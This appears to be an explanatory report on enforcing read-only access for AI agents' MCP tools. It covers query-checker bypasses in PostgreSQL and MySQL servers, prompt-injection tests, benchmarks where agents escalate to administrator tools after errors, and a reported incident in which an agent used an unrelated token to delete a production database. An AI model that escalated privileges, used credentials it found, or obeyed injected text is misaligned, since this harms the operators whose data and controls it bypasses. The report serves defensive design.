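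A program could inspect each call and label the call instead of the tool. Model Context Protocol lists annotations that change between calls as an open question for the interest group. Labeling calls is difficult because the program has to understand their arguments. Even in SQL, where commands that read data usually begin with SELECT, the first word doesn't reliably show whether a command changes data. A SELECT can call a stored function that changes data, and in PostgreSQL, a popular database, a statement that begins with WITH can contain a deletion. A shell command may start a script whose contents don't appear in the command. In a browser, the website determines what a click does, as customers of 37signals discovered.

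The cautious approach is to class these tools by the most they can do, which means treating all three as write tools. A designer who wants the agent only to read can often replace them with narrower tools. Suppose the invented utility's engineers want the assistant to look up pump temperatures. Instead of a general SQL tool, they could write one that accepts only a pump number, a start time and an end time. The tool would pass these values as data to a fixed, parameterised query, the same technique that protects web forms. If the query only reads, no choice of pump or time can turn it into a write.

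Narrow tools are also useful when the agent does need to change something. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to change an employee's manager. One tool updates that field through the personnel system, which sends the usual notifications and keeps an audit record. Another writes directly to the database with SQL, which bypasses the system's checks. Both tools have write access, but someone is more likely to notice a mistake made with the first.

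Narrow tools are less convenient than a general one. Someone has to write and maintain each one, and an engineer will eventually ask a question that none of them can answer. A general tool handles the new question immediately, which probably helps explain its popularity.

### What public MCP tools do

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) measures how common it has become for agents' tools to take actions. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected MCP servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Smithery, a public registry. Removing duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly defined tools left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, the count that Surapani and colleagues cite.

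Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, sorted each tool into one of three classes. Perception tools access and read data, reasoning tools analyse data or ideas, and action tools directly modify something outside the agent. To check the labels, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each classified 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Stein estimated usage from monthly downloads on two large software registries. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of this estimated usage over the study's 16 months, which ended in February 2026. General tools for controlling browsers and computers accounted for much of the rise. But action tools made up only 36% of the tools that developers had published, while 51% were perception tools, which only read. So the servers that people download most tend to include tools that act.

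The usage figures are rough. Only 3,854 of the servers had download data, and a download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent called its tools. Stein also counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server offers twenty tools for clicking and typing and two for reading pages, each installation adds twenty action uses and two perception uses, even when the agent only reads pages. The data leave out private tools and many servers that run remotely, and Stein cautions that they may mostly show what developers are trying out. They are good evidence that what developers install has shifted, but not that 65% of agents' tool calls change something.

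Stein's classes also don't match the four questions exactly. He classifies an agent's memory tools as reasoning, although saving a memory changes stored state and may affect what the agent does later. He classifies internet search as perception, although a search sends words to an outside company. A designer who treated all perception and reasoning tools as read-only would therefore allow some writes.

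General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run any code, are the hardest to label. They were 14% of the published tools but about 45% of downloads, and 94% of the downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that could act.

### How far labellers agree

Parkinson and colleagues tested whether two careful labellers would sort tools the same way. They needed labels for 3,264 simulated tools for an experiment on whether agents choose less powerful tools when they can see how powerful each one is. The labels were read, write and administer. Administer covered tools with unusually broad powers, such as one that used master credentials to update every company directory at once.

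A language model drafted the labels from the tools' names and descriptions, following written rules. One of the researchers checked a sample, and the team clarified the rules where the researcher's labels differed from the model's. Someone not otherwise involved in the study then labelled a new sample of 150 tools without seeing the existing labels.

The two sets of labels matched for 82% of the tools. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Most disagreements were about how powerful a write was: in 20 of the 27, the independent rater chose "administer" for a tool labelled "write" in the draft. At most seven of the 150 tools, therefore, caused disagreement about whether they were read-only.

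This is encouraging for anyone who mainly wants to separate reading from writing, but the evidence is limited. The study had only one independent rater, and the tools were simulated. Their descriptions were often explicit that a tool bypassed checks, whereas real descriptions may be vague or out of date. If a description omits that a tool marks messages as read, two people can agree that the tool is read-only and both be wrong.

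A utility could copy the method with little effort by having two people label each tool separately and compare their labels. Where the labels differ, the safer choice is the higher class until someone has tested the tool.

### Ten tools at the invented utility

The hypothetical maintenance assistant began with tools for past readings, repair records and work orders. Suppose its developers now propose a wider set of ten tools. The third column lists, by number, the questions answered "yes" for each tool.

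| Tool | What it does | Questions | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read historian | Fetches past readings from the office replica | None | Read |
| Search manuals | Finds passages in the utility's library of pump manuals | None | Read |
| Read mailbox | Opens messages sent to the maintenance team | Perhaps 1 | Read, if it leaves messages unmarked |
| Fetch web page | Downloads a page from any address | 3, perhaps 1 | Write, unless restricted |
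| Query asset database | Runs SQL written by the model on equipment and repair records | 1 | Write, unless restricted |
| Save note to shared folder | Creates or replaces a text file | 1 and 4 | Write |
| Create work order | Adds a job to the maintenance schedule | 1 and 4 | Write |
| Send message | Emails staff or contractors | 1, 3 and 4 | Write |
| Set pump speed | Sends a new set point to a PLC | 1 and 2 | Write |
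| Run script | Runs any code on an office server | All four | Write, with administrator-like reach |

Whether *read mailbox* is read-only depends on which command it uses to fetch messages. In IMAP, a common protocol for reading email, the ordinary command for fetching a message's text also marks the message as seen. A variant called PEEK leaves it unmarked, so a tool that uses PEEK is read-only. The tool still brings text from strangers into the prompt, so its results may not be safe to follow.

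*Fetch web page* does more than read, because each request goes to an outside server and can carry information in the address. Some sites also change data in response to a GET request, which matters most if the tool uses a browser in which someone has logged in. The developers could restrict the tool to a few pump manufacturers' public sites, without a login. A reviewer might then accept it as read access, with a note that its requests still go to outside servers.

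*Query asset database* sounds like a read-only tool, but it accepts any database command. If its account can edit records, the assistant could change a pump's maintenance interval or delete its repair history. The developers could replace the tool with two or three fixed queries, or give it a read-only account.

*Save note to shared folder* may be harmless if engineers only use the notes as reminders. But if a scheduling program imports every file in that folder overnight, a note in the right format would change the schedule, even though the note tool has no access to the scheduling program. The reviewer has to check who and what reads the folder, and check again whenever someone connects a new program to it.

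*Create work order* and *send message* are clearly writes, but how serious they are depends on what the recipients do. A work order is less serious if it waits for a supervisor's decision than if it goes straight to a contractor's phone, and a message to the engineer who asked the question is less serious than one to an outside address.

*Set pump speed* would be write access even if the plant's firewall currently blocked it. The class should depend on the tool's purpose, since someone may later change the firewall without looking at the assistant's list of tools.

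*Run script* can make the other nine labels meaningless. If the server it runs on holds the passwords for the mailbox and the asset database, a script can use them directly and bypass the limits built into the narrower tools. A reviewer should look for a tool like this first, because removing *send message* may not stop the assistant from sending messages while *run script* is still on the list.

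## Choosing where read-only access is enforced

Suppose the invented utility's engineers want to keep the general *query asset database* tool because its narrower replacements can't answer every question. The developers then have to prevent it from writing to the database. A query passes through several pieces of software between the model and the stored records, and any of them could block writes.

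| Where the rule sits | What it guarantees when it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The tool server's own check | The server passes on only what it classes as a read | The check interprets every query as the database will |
| A gateway or cloud policy | Agents can't call tools marked as writing | The marks are correct, and every call takes this route |
| The account or database role | The database rejects writes that the account has no permission for | Someone set the permissions correctly, and the agent can't use another account |
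| The sandbox and network | The agent's programs reach only listed files and addresses | Nothing on the list offers a way to write |
| A one-way copy of the data | Changes to the copy don't affect the original | The agent has no other route to the original |

An instruction telling the model not to write is missing from the table because a model can fail to follow it.

### The PostgreSQL tool servers

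In November 2024, Anthropic released a reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, with a tool that accepted any SQL query but was supposed only to read. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how the server handled each call:

1. It took a database connection from a shared pool.
2. It told PostgreSQL to begin a read-only transaction, a group of commands during which the database rejects changes.
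3. It sent the model's query.
4. It cancelled the transaction and returned the connection to the pool.

If the query was a single command to delete a table, PostgreSQL rejected it. But the software that sent the query accepted several commands in one string. The first could end the transaction, and the next would then run with all the account's normal permissions. By the fourth step, there was no transaction left to cancel. An attacker without access to the server could exploit this by getting the agent to pass on such a string, for example by asking a customer-service chatbot to run it.

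Datadog's patch sends the query as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to one command, and closes the connection after every call. Another researcher had reported the flaw eight days after the server's release, and Datadog reported it independently in April 2025. Anthropic corrected the source code on 29 May and archived the server the same day. In August, however, the downloadable package still had the flaw and was getting about 21,000 downloads a week. A reviewer therefore has to check the installed version, because it may not include a fix made in the source code.

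Amazon's PostgreSQL server relied instead on a list of forbidden inputs. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a 4 September bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, disclosed that the list was incomplete, so a crafted query could change data in read-only mode. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed that a query could also make the database's host machine run operating-system commands, even with the server in its default read-only mode. The second flaw affected only databases that customers managed themselves, and only if the server's account had permission to run programs on the host or was a superuser, which bypasses permission checks.

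Version 1.1.7 fixed both flaws. Amazon had released it on 25 June, according to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, so customers who updated promptly had the fix ten weeks before the first bulletin.

Also on 9 September, AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reported that comments inside a query could bypass the read-only check in Amazon's MySQL server. The bulletin calls read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says the database user's permissions are the effective boundary.

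*MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026) reports that the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand published a series in July 2026 showing ways around read-only mode in 14 such servers, including MariaDB's official one. Vivek, whose company sells database dashboards, sorts the failures into three groups. Some servers had gaps in their lists of forbidden commands. Others allowed several commands in one query, or a write after a harmless opening. The rest pasted a tool's arguments straight into SQL, which left them open to ordinary SQL injection. At least one attack on PostgreSQL could run code on the database's host.

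### Why query checkers fail

A checker uses the text of a query to predict what the database will do. The prediction can be wrong because the database uses its own parser and because the result also depends on things outside the text, such as the contents of a stored function. A wrong prediction can let a write through.

The crudest checks test only the first word of a query. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, an entry in a public list of software flaws, describes a server that checked whether a query began with SELECT, although its database driver would run any further commands in the string. OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* describes a similar flaw in ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases. Its read-only tool also searched the query for forbidden phrases, but it missed some commands that make changes. Moving the check from the tool server to a proxy therefore doesn't solve the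 problem if the proxy still relies on matching words in the query.

Parsing the query properly is better. Postgres MCP Pro, another server, breaks each query into its grammatical parts and compares the functions it calls with an approved list. *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the server checked the functions in only some parts of a query. A query could call an unapproved function in an unchecked part and read files on the host, which might include passwords.

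Modbus requests are easier to filter than SQL because the filter checks the same function code that the controller acts on. SQL has no field that marks a statement as a read, so a checker has to interpret the whole language exactly as the database does, including features added in each new version.

A checker is still worth having because it takes little effort to add, catches ordinary mistakes and can return a clear error that helps the model correct its query. A reviewer can test it with the same before-and-after comparison used for any other tool, sending it various writes, including several commands in one string and a function that changes data.

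### Database roles

An administrator grants each PostgreSQL account, called a role, permission to read or change particular tables. Before running a command, PostgreSQL works out which tables it would affect and checks the role's permissions. Comments, extra commands and unusual wording can't get a command past this check, because the program that checks the command also runs it. If Anthropic's server had used a role without write permission, an attacker could still have ended the transaction, but the deletion that followed would have failed.

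AWS calls a role with minimal permissions the strongest control for its PostgreSQL server. For read-only use, it recommends granting only the permissions to connect, to use the relevant schemas (groups of tables) and to select data from them. It also recommends making all the role's transactions read-only, but in PostgreSQL this is usually a default that a session can switch off, so the missing write permissions are the main protection.

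A role that someone has named "readonly" may still be able to make changes for several reasons:

- *It owns something.* A table's owner can alter or delete it without any further permission.
- *It belongs to another role.* It may then be able to use that role's permissions as well as its own.
- *It has the permissions that everyone gets.* By default, every PostgreSQL role can create temporary tables and run most functions that users have written. Before version 15, every role could also create permanent tables in the shared "public" schema, and an upgraded database may still allow this.
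- *It can run a function with someone else's permissions.* A function normally uses the caller's permissions, but its author can make it use the owner's. *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check* notes that such functions can get around even a checker that parses SQL.
- *It can reach the host machine.* PostgreSQL has predefined roles for reading files, writing files and running programs on the database's host. Crunchy Data's *Predefined Roles*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual, warns that these roles bypass the database's permission checks on files and could lead to superuser access. In MySQL, the permission to look for is FILE.
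- *It can interrupt other users.* Another predefined role can cancel their queries or end their sessions.

PostgreSQL also offers a role that grants read access to every table and view but no write access. This role would still let the maintenance assistant read personnel records it doesn't need, because they are in the same database as the pump records.

Table permissions don't cover everything a session can do. Datadog Security Labs found that even with a restricted role, an attacker could change the settings of a pooled connection, and the next caller would inherit them. In its example, one call reduced the query time limit to a millisecond, so other people's queries failed until the connection closed. Using a new connection for every call prevents this but is slower.

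The main drawback of a dedicated role is the administrative work. Someone has to create it, extend it when the agent needs another table, and manage its password. Many developers seem to skip this. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the permissions requested in the setup instructions of 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases with the commands in their code. For 207 servers (81.5%), the requested permissions exceeded what the code appeared to need. The instructions for 47 servers specified root, superuser or all permissions, and 31 of those servers contained only commands for selecting and inserting data. One server's instructions recommended a superuser account for code that read three tables.

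The 81.5% may be too high, because Ma and colleagues couldn't count queries that a server creates only while running. A server built to run whatever SQL a model writes could need permissions that its code doesn't show. That doesn't explain the case of the server that read three tables.

Several agents often share one database account. If a reporting agent and a maintenance agent log in with the same name, the database has to give them the same permissions. Bytebase, a vendor of database tools, points out that the audit log also can't show which agent deleted a record. It also warns that the SQL Server connection option "ApplicationIntent=ReadOnly" only directs queries to a suitable replica and doesn't block writes on a standalone database.

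To test a role, a reviewer should log in with the tool's credentials, bypassing the tool server, and try to insert, change and delete records in a test copy of the database. Checking the role's memberships, the objects it owns and the functions it can run should reveal most of the indirect ways it could write data.

### Gateways and cloud policies

A gateway sits between agents and tool servers and can allow or block each call. The July 2026 version of MCP makes this easier by supporting routing by request header, according to Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026). An organisation can then write one rule for many agents instead of configuring every server.

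Google Cloud offers something similar for its own MCP servers. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* explains how an administrator can attach a "deny policy" to a project, a folder of projects or the whole organisation. When an agent calls a tool, Google's permission system checks the "tool.isReadOnly" attribute. The example policy blocks the call if the attribute is false or missing.

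The policies work only with Google Cloud's own servers, so Google both marks the tools and enforces the policy. This avoids the main weakness of annotations, which is that an unknown party may have written them, but customers still depend on Google marking the tools correctly. A mark also works best on a tool that only reads or only writes. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists two tools for running SQL in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One accepts any query, including deletions, and the other is read-only. Google recommends the read-only tool where possible, and administrators can require it with a deny policy.

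Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* describes two permission checks on each call. The caller needs permission to call MCP tools and permission to use the underlying resource, such as a dataset. The read-only condition applies only to the first check. If the agent's account has permission to delete a dataset, the condition stops the agent from doing so through an MCP tool but doesn't remove the permission. An agent with a command line could still use the account to delete the dataset through BigQuery's ordinary interface, so the administrator should also remove the write permission from the account.

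The policy takes about a dozen lines. Google's example applies to everyone in the project, so it would also block people whose agents legitimately make changes. The policy can't control the Resource Manager server. A reviewer can test the policy by calling a write tool and then attempting the same change through the ordinary interface with the same account. Only the second test shows whether the account itself is read-only.

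### GitHub's read-only mode

GitHub's MCP server lets agents work with code and with the issues and pull requests where programmers discuss it. It has a read-only mode, which users of the hosted version can turn on with a line in the agent program's configuration. According to GitHub, the agent can then read code, issues and pull requests but can't push changes.

Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) tested a local copy of the server in July. In read-only mode, the tools that write disappeared from the list, and when the tester called one by name, the server returned an error that no such tool existed. The server uses each tool's readOnlyHint to decide whether to keep it, and treats a tool without annotations as a write. GitHub's developers write both the hints and the code that acts on them, so here the hint does control access. Labeling a tool that creates a repository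 is also easier than predicting the effect of any possible SQL query.

However, the mode works only if the server enforces it correctly. A user reported on GitHub that the read-only option had no effect in version 0.31.0 when the server ran over HTTP. The user started the server with the option on, called a write tool, and found a new branch in the repository. GitHub's fix shows that the program had never passed the option to its HTTP component. The developers added automated tests and a check that applies to every HTTP request. Attempting one harmless write would have revealed the fault, but inspecting the configuration would not have, because the configuration was correct.

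Model Context Protocol reported in March 2026 that about 17% of the server's users had turned on read-only mode. Some of the other 83% may have wanted the agent to write, and others may have restricted its access token instead. A fine-grained token, the nearest equivalent to a database role, limits an agent to particular repositories and operations. GitHub enforces those limits whichever program uses the token, so they still apply if the agent calls GitHub without going through the MCP server. Classmethod recommends using a fine-grained token together with read-only mode.

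### Sandboxes and network rules

Sandboxes and network rules apply to every program inside their boundary, including a script the agent has just written. If the invented utility allowed the assistant's server to contact only the asset database and the historian replica, *run script* couldn't reach a PLC or the mail server, even if it found their passwords.

Most network rules can't distinguish a read from a write, because queries and deletions travel to the database over the same connection, which is often encrypted. The rules work well for blocking an agent from a whole system, but if the agent has to read from that system, they must be combined with a read-only database role or a copy of the data. They also have to cover the machines that run the MCP servers, since a sandbox around only the agent, like the one in Codex, doesn't restrict those servers.

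Ma and colleagues built a program called MAP that can apply different limits to two MCP servers even when they share a database account. It runs in the operating system of the machine that hosts both the servers and the database. An administrator sets a limit of read, write or administer for each server. When a server sends a query, MAP identifies the sender, classifies the command and blocks any command that exceeds the sender's limit.

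The researchers tested MAP on 123 working servers. It blocked the out-of-role commands they injected, even from servers with a superuser password, and the legitimate operations they ran still worked. It added an average of 28 microseconds to each query and reduced median throughput by 13.6%. But MAP classifies a query by its first keyword, so it has the same weakness as other text checkers. It also passes message formats it doesn't support through to the database. The researchers tested PostgreSQL's simple query messages, but prepared statements, which Datadog's patch uses, are sent in a different format. MAP is therefore a useful backup where accounts have too many permissions, but correcting the permissions is safer.

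The usual drawback of a sandbox is that legitimate work sometimes fails until someone adds an address to the allowlist. A reviewer can test the boundary by running a program inside the sandbox that tries to contact a controller, the mail server and an outside website, and confirming that all three attempts fail.

### One-way copies

If the assistant reads a copy, its mistakes can't damage the original unless it can also access the original another way. How well this protection works depends on how the data reaches the copy.

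PostgreSQL can maintain a standby, a second server that continuously receives changes from the main one. While it remains a standby, it rejects changes to its data, even from a superuser. But it normally has the same accounts and passwords as the main server, so an agent that can reach the main server can log in there with the password it uses on the standby. A superuser can also turn the standby into an independent, writable server or run programs on its host. The agent should therefore have a read-only role even on the standby, and a firewall should block it from reaching the main server.

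Another method is a scheduled export, in which a program on the original database's side copies selected tables to a separate database for the assistant. Unlike with a standby, the assistant's side needs no password for the original, and the export can leave out confidential columns. But if the program runs on the assistant's side, it has to hold a password for the original, and an agent that can run scripts there might find it.

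Copies need storage and maintenance, and each one is another set of records to protect. They can also be out of date. A standby is usually seconds behind, but if the assistant reads from a nightly export, it could recommend a repair that a technician finished that morning. The copy needs write protection too, because an assistant that can write to it could leave a false temperature that an engineer might act on.

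A reviewer can change a test record in the original and time how long the change takes to appear in the copy. The reviewer can also check whether the assistant is really cut off from the original by trying to connect to it from the assistant's machine with every password stored there.

### Comparison with industrial controls

| Place | Industrial counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server's check | A key switch that the controller's own software reads | The software also has to interpret each query |
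| Gateway or cloud policy | A firewall that permits listed Modbus codes | A vendor's mark replaces a code fixed by the protocol |
| Database role | A limit enforced by the equipment that receives the command | An administrator can remove it with one command |
| Sandbox and network | Zones and conduits | A permitted connection often carries both reads and writes |
| One-way copy | A one-way gateway feeding a replica | Software usually controls the direction |

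A copy comes closest to a one-way gateway, because the agent's queries never reach the original. A copy fed by a hardware gateway, as with the invented utility's historian, has the same protection as in a plant. A copy fed by exports sent from the original's side is the next closest. A standby is slightly further away, because it keeps a two-way network connection to the main server.

With a database role, the agent's commands reach the original database, which rejects the harmful ones. This resembles the NRC's requirement that a safety system contain its own protection against bad messages. An ordinary Modbus controller can't do this because it can't tell who sent a command. A role is weaker than a gateway because it depends on the database software having no flaws and on nobody widening the permissions later. It is probably good enough for repair records, which the utility can restore from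 a backup, but it would be hard to justify for the controller that runs a pump when a gateway is available.

The developers of the hypothetical assistant could therefore give it a dedicated read-only role on a standby of the asset database and allow the assistant's server to contact only that standby and the historian replica. They could keep the query checker for its error messages. If an injected instruction caused a write query and the checker missed it, the role and the standby would each still reject the write.

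## What agents do when stronger tools or credentials are within reach

Some models usually pick a weaker tool whenever one will do, but others often don't, especially after a weaker tool has failed. Leaving *run script* on the hypothetical assistant's list, with an instruction to use it only as a last resort, would be easier than setting up restricted roles and copies, but it would rely on the model to pick the weaker tool.

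### Choosing between tools that all work

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are ordinary, and three are over-powerful because, for example, they use administrator rights, skip an approval step or expose more data than the task needs. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient, so an agent never has to use an over-powerful one.

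The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call succeeds. Over-powerful tools succeed on the first call. The agent has five turns, and the researchers count its choice as premature if it calls an over-powerful tool before trying every ordinary one.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, two small models that anyone can download. Parkinson and colleagues quote the benchmark's rates for larger models: 33.3% for Qwen3.5-397B, 31.8% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 21.0% for Kimi K2.5, 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

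Agents turned to over-powerful tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose one first in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. In one of the benchmark's education tasks, a user asks the small model Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returns an error with a request to try again. Two other ordinary tools are available, but the agent calls an administrator's tool that bypasses the enrolment rules. It then tells the user that it enrolled the student "via administrative override".

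Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures make a model less confident in the ordinary tools. Models most often chose tools that used higher authority or skipped a safety check, and least often chose tools that affected more people or systems than necessary. This is a concern for a utility, whose safeguards include approval steps that slow people down.

### Instructions and further training

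Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but that model's premature use of over-powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. On a second model, premature use fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to choose a less powerful tool for a harmless one, such as enrolling a student.

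Instructing agents to follow least privilege reduced premature use of stronger tools, but the effect was smaller once ordinary tools had failed. Training models to avoid premature use worked better. The researchers trained three small models on about 2,000 examples of careful tool choice, then let them practise in a simulator that rewarded finishing with ordinary tools and penalised premature use of stronger ones. The rate of premature use fell from 64.9% to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B, and the best of the three models reached 18.9%. Scores on general tests fell only slightly.

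In both the simulator used for practice and the benchmark, ordinary tools failed once and then worked. The models may therefore have partly learned that a second try succeeds, which is not always true of real tools. A follow-up by Tu and Tu, *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), trained a model of similar size. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Least-Privilege Post-Training for Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), the model's rate of errors involving excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%.

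### Showing agents the privilege of each tool

A model might choose better if it could see how powerful each tool is. Parkinson and colleagues ran the same 544 tasks on eight models under five conditions:

1. The model receives no extra information.
2. The system prompt contains a least-privilege instruction, which includes advice to retry a failed tool or try others at the same level first.
3. Each tool's description ends with a label giving its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10.
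4. The model receives both the instruction and the labels.
5. Each description ends with a note of the same format about the tool's typical response time.

The fifth condition is a control that adds response times to the descriptions. Any added structured text might change a model's choices, so a fall in premature use under the third condition alone wouldn't prove that information about privilege had caused it. The response times didn't significantly reduce premature use on any model, and they increased it by 12.1 percentage points on DeepSeek-v3.2 and 5.7 on Qwen3-8B, so the content of the privilege labels made a difference.

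The first four columns of figures show how often each model used an over-powerful tool prematurely, and the last shows how often it used one at any point.

| Model | No information | Labels | Instruction | Both | Any use, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 39.3% |
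| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 3.3% |

Labels alone reduced premature use by up to 19.3 percentage points, on Qwen3.5-397B. But the last column is much higher than the one before it for most models, because a choice no longer counts as premature once the agent has tried all three ordinary tools. Each of those tools would have worked on a second call, so the agent still didn't need an over-powerful one.

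In one task, publishing an article, labels delayed escalation but didn't prevent it. With no extra information, Qwen3.5-397B tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to an over-powerful tool. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once, got an error from each and then called the same over-powerful tool. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, and the retry worked. The labels indicated which tools to try first but not what to do when they failed, whereas the instruction included advice to retry.

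The better measure is therefore safe completion, the share of tasks that an agent finishes without using an over-powerful tool. For Qwen3.5-397B, safe completion rose from 18.8% to 21.5% with labels, 39.5% with the instruction and 51.1% with both. Among models that often escalated, 51.1% was the best result with both. Even then, the model used an over-powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks.

An agent can also behave well and still have a low safe-completion rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished only 19.9% of tasks in the first condition, mostly because it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. A utility would probably prefer that to an agent that always finishes the task by whatever means it can find. Llama-3.1-8B also rarely escalated, but often because it called tools that didn't exist. With labels, its completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2%.

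Labels are easy to add, so a developer who can't remove a powerful tool should use them together with an instruction. Like MCP's annotations, though, the labels have to come from a trusted source. When the researchers replaced 30% of the labeled costs with random numbers, most of the benefit remained on the two models they tested. This means small mistakes do little harm, but it also suggests that a model may follow a label an attacker has falsified.

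Ranking permissions on a single scale doesn't always identify the least powerful choice. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. About 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and 3.2% of Google tasks could be done with more than one minimal set of permissions, each allowing different operations. If one permission lets an agent read every mailbox and another lets it edit one calendar, which is weaker depends on what the organisation most wants to protect.

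### What the simulations leave out

Both studies used invented tools and scripted errors. In real work, an ordinary tool may be down all day or able to do only half the job, and using a stronger one may then be reasonable. The over-powerful tools in the studies also always worked, but a real administrator's tool may fail.

The exact rates depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B used over-powerful tools prematurely in 55.9% of tasks in the original study but 12.9% in the later one. Parkinson and colleagues also ran each condition only once. Newer models may behave differently, though probably not perfectly. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* cites another benchmark, FORTIS, in which ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed substantial over-privilege.

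Even a low rate of using over-powerful tools adds up over many tasks. With both labels and the instruction, GPT-5.2 used one in 2.4% of tasks. An agent with an independent 2.4% chance of using one each time an ordinary tool failed would have a 91% chance of doing so at least once in 100 failures. Real failures aren't independent and differ from the benchmark's, but an agent that runs all day may encounter 100 of them within weeks.

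### Privileges under attack

ToolPrivBench has no attacker, but Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) included one in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*. Their test system, GrantBox, connects agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for managing cloud systems, databases, email and files. They combined 100 legitimate requests with 50 malicious ones, which each gave a plausible reason for the action, and inserted the malicious requests into outside material that the agent would read.

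The attacks succeeded an average of 84.8% of the time across GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-v3. The rate was 90.6% when agents chose each step after seeing the last result, and 79.1% when they wrote a complete plan first. Planning made every model except DeepSeek-v3 more resistant. Some models asked for confirmation before destroying data, but attacks that involved destroying data still succeeded more than 72% of the time for every model, even when the models planned first.

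These results are for models without added defences, tested against attacks that the researchers designed to be persuasive. A deployed agent with filters and approval prompts should do better. But an attacker can use injected text to request the most powerful tool available, so a model's tendency to choose weaker tools offers little protection once it follows that text.

### Letting a model write its own permissions

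If people don't have time to write a policy for every task, a model could write one before the agent starts work, and other software could enforce it. Yan, Weng and colleagues test this in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) with AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 command-line tasks. The model sees the task and the files, then lists which files the agent may read, write or execute. Programs check whether the agent can still do the task with those permissions and whether an attack succeeds.

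According to the summary in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), models both left out permissions that the task needed and granted ones that were unused or sensitive. Telling a model to be stricter would probably make it leave out more of the permissions it needs, while telling it to be more generous would make it grant more that it doesn't. A model's list might still be a useful first draft, but a person should check it against the task before it is enforced.

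### Credentials found while reading

In the cases so far, someone had given the agent the powerful tool, but an agent can also gain access by reading a password or an API token in a file it opens. An API token is a string of characters that a program sends to prove it has permission. Passwords and tokens are ordinary text, so the model can copy them into its next tool call. The agent then has whatever access the credential grants for as long as it remains valid.

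With only document search, an agent can find a password but can't log in with it. If the agent can also run commands or send web requests, it can log in. Its read-only role and restricted tools then no longer limit what it can change, because the service accepts the password as valid and has no record of where it came from.

A deletion at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses, happened in this way on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

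1. An agent in the coding program Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is for testing. It found that a credential didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway.
3. It searched for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It used the token in a single request to Railway's API, which deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database.

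Sources disagree about which credential the agent found. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that it was an AWS key. Crane says it was a Railway token he had created to add and remove web domains. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says it was a Railway token, stored on the user's machine. The trade publication SecureWorld, in *When the Machine Guesses*, describes a token from an unrelated file that the agent used on Railway. The AWS version is almost certainly wrong, because the two companies involved had different interests and still agree that it was a Railway token.

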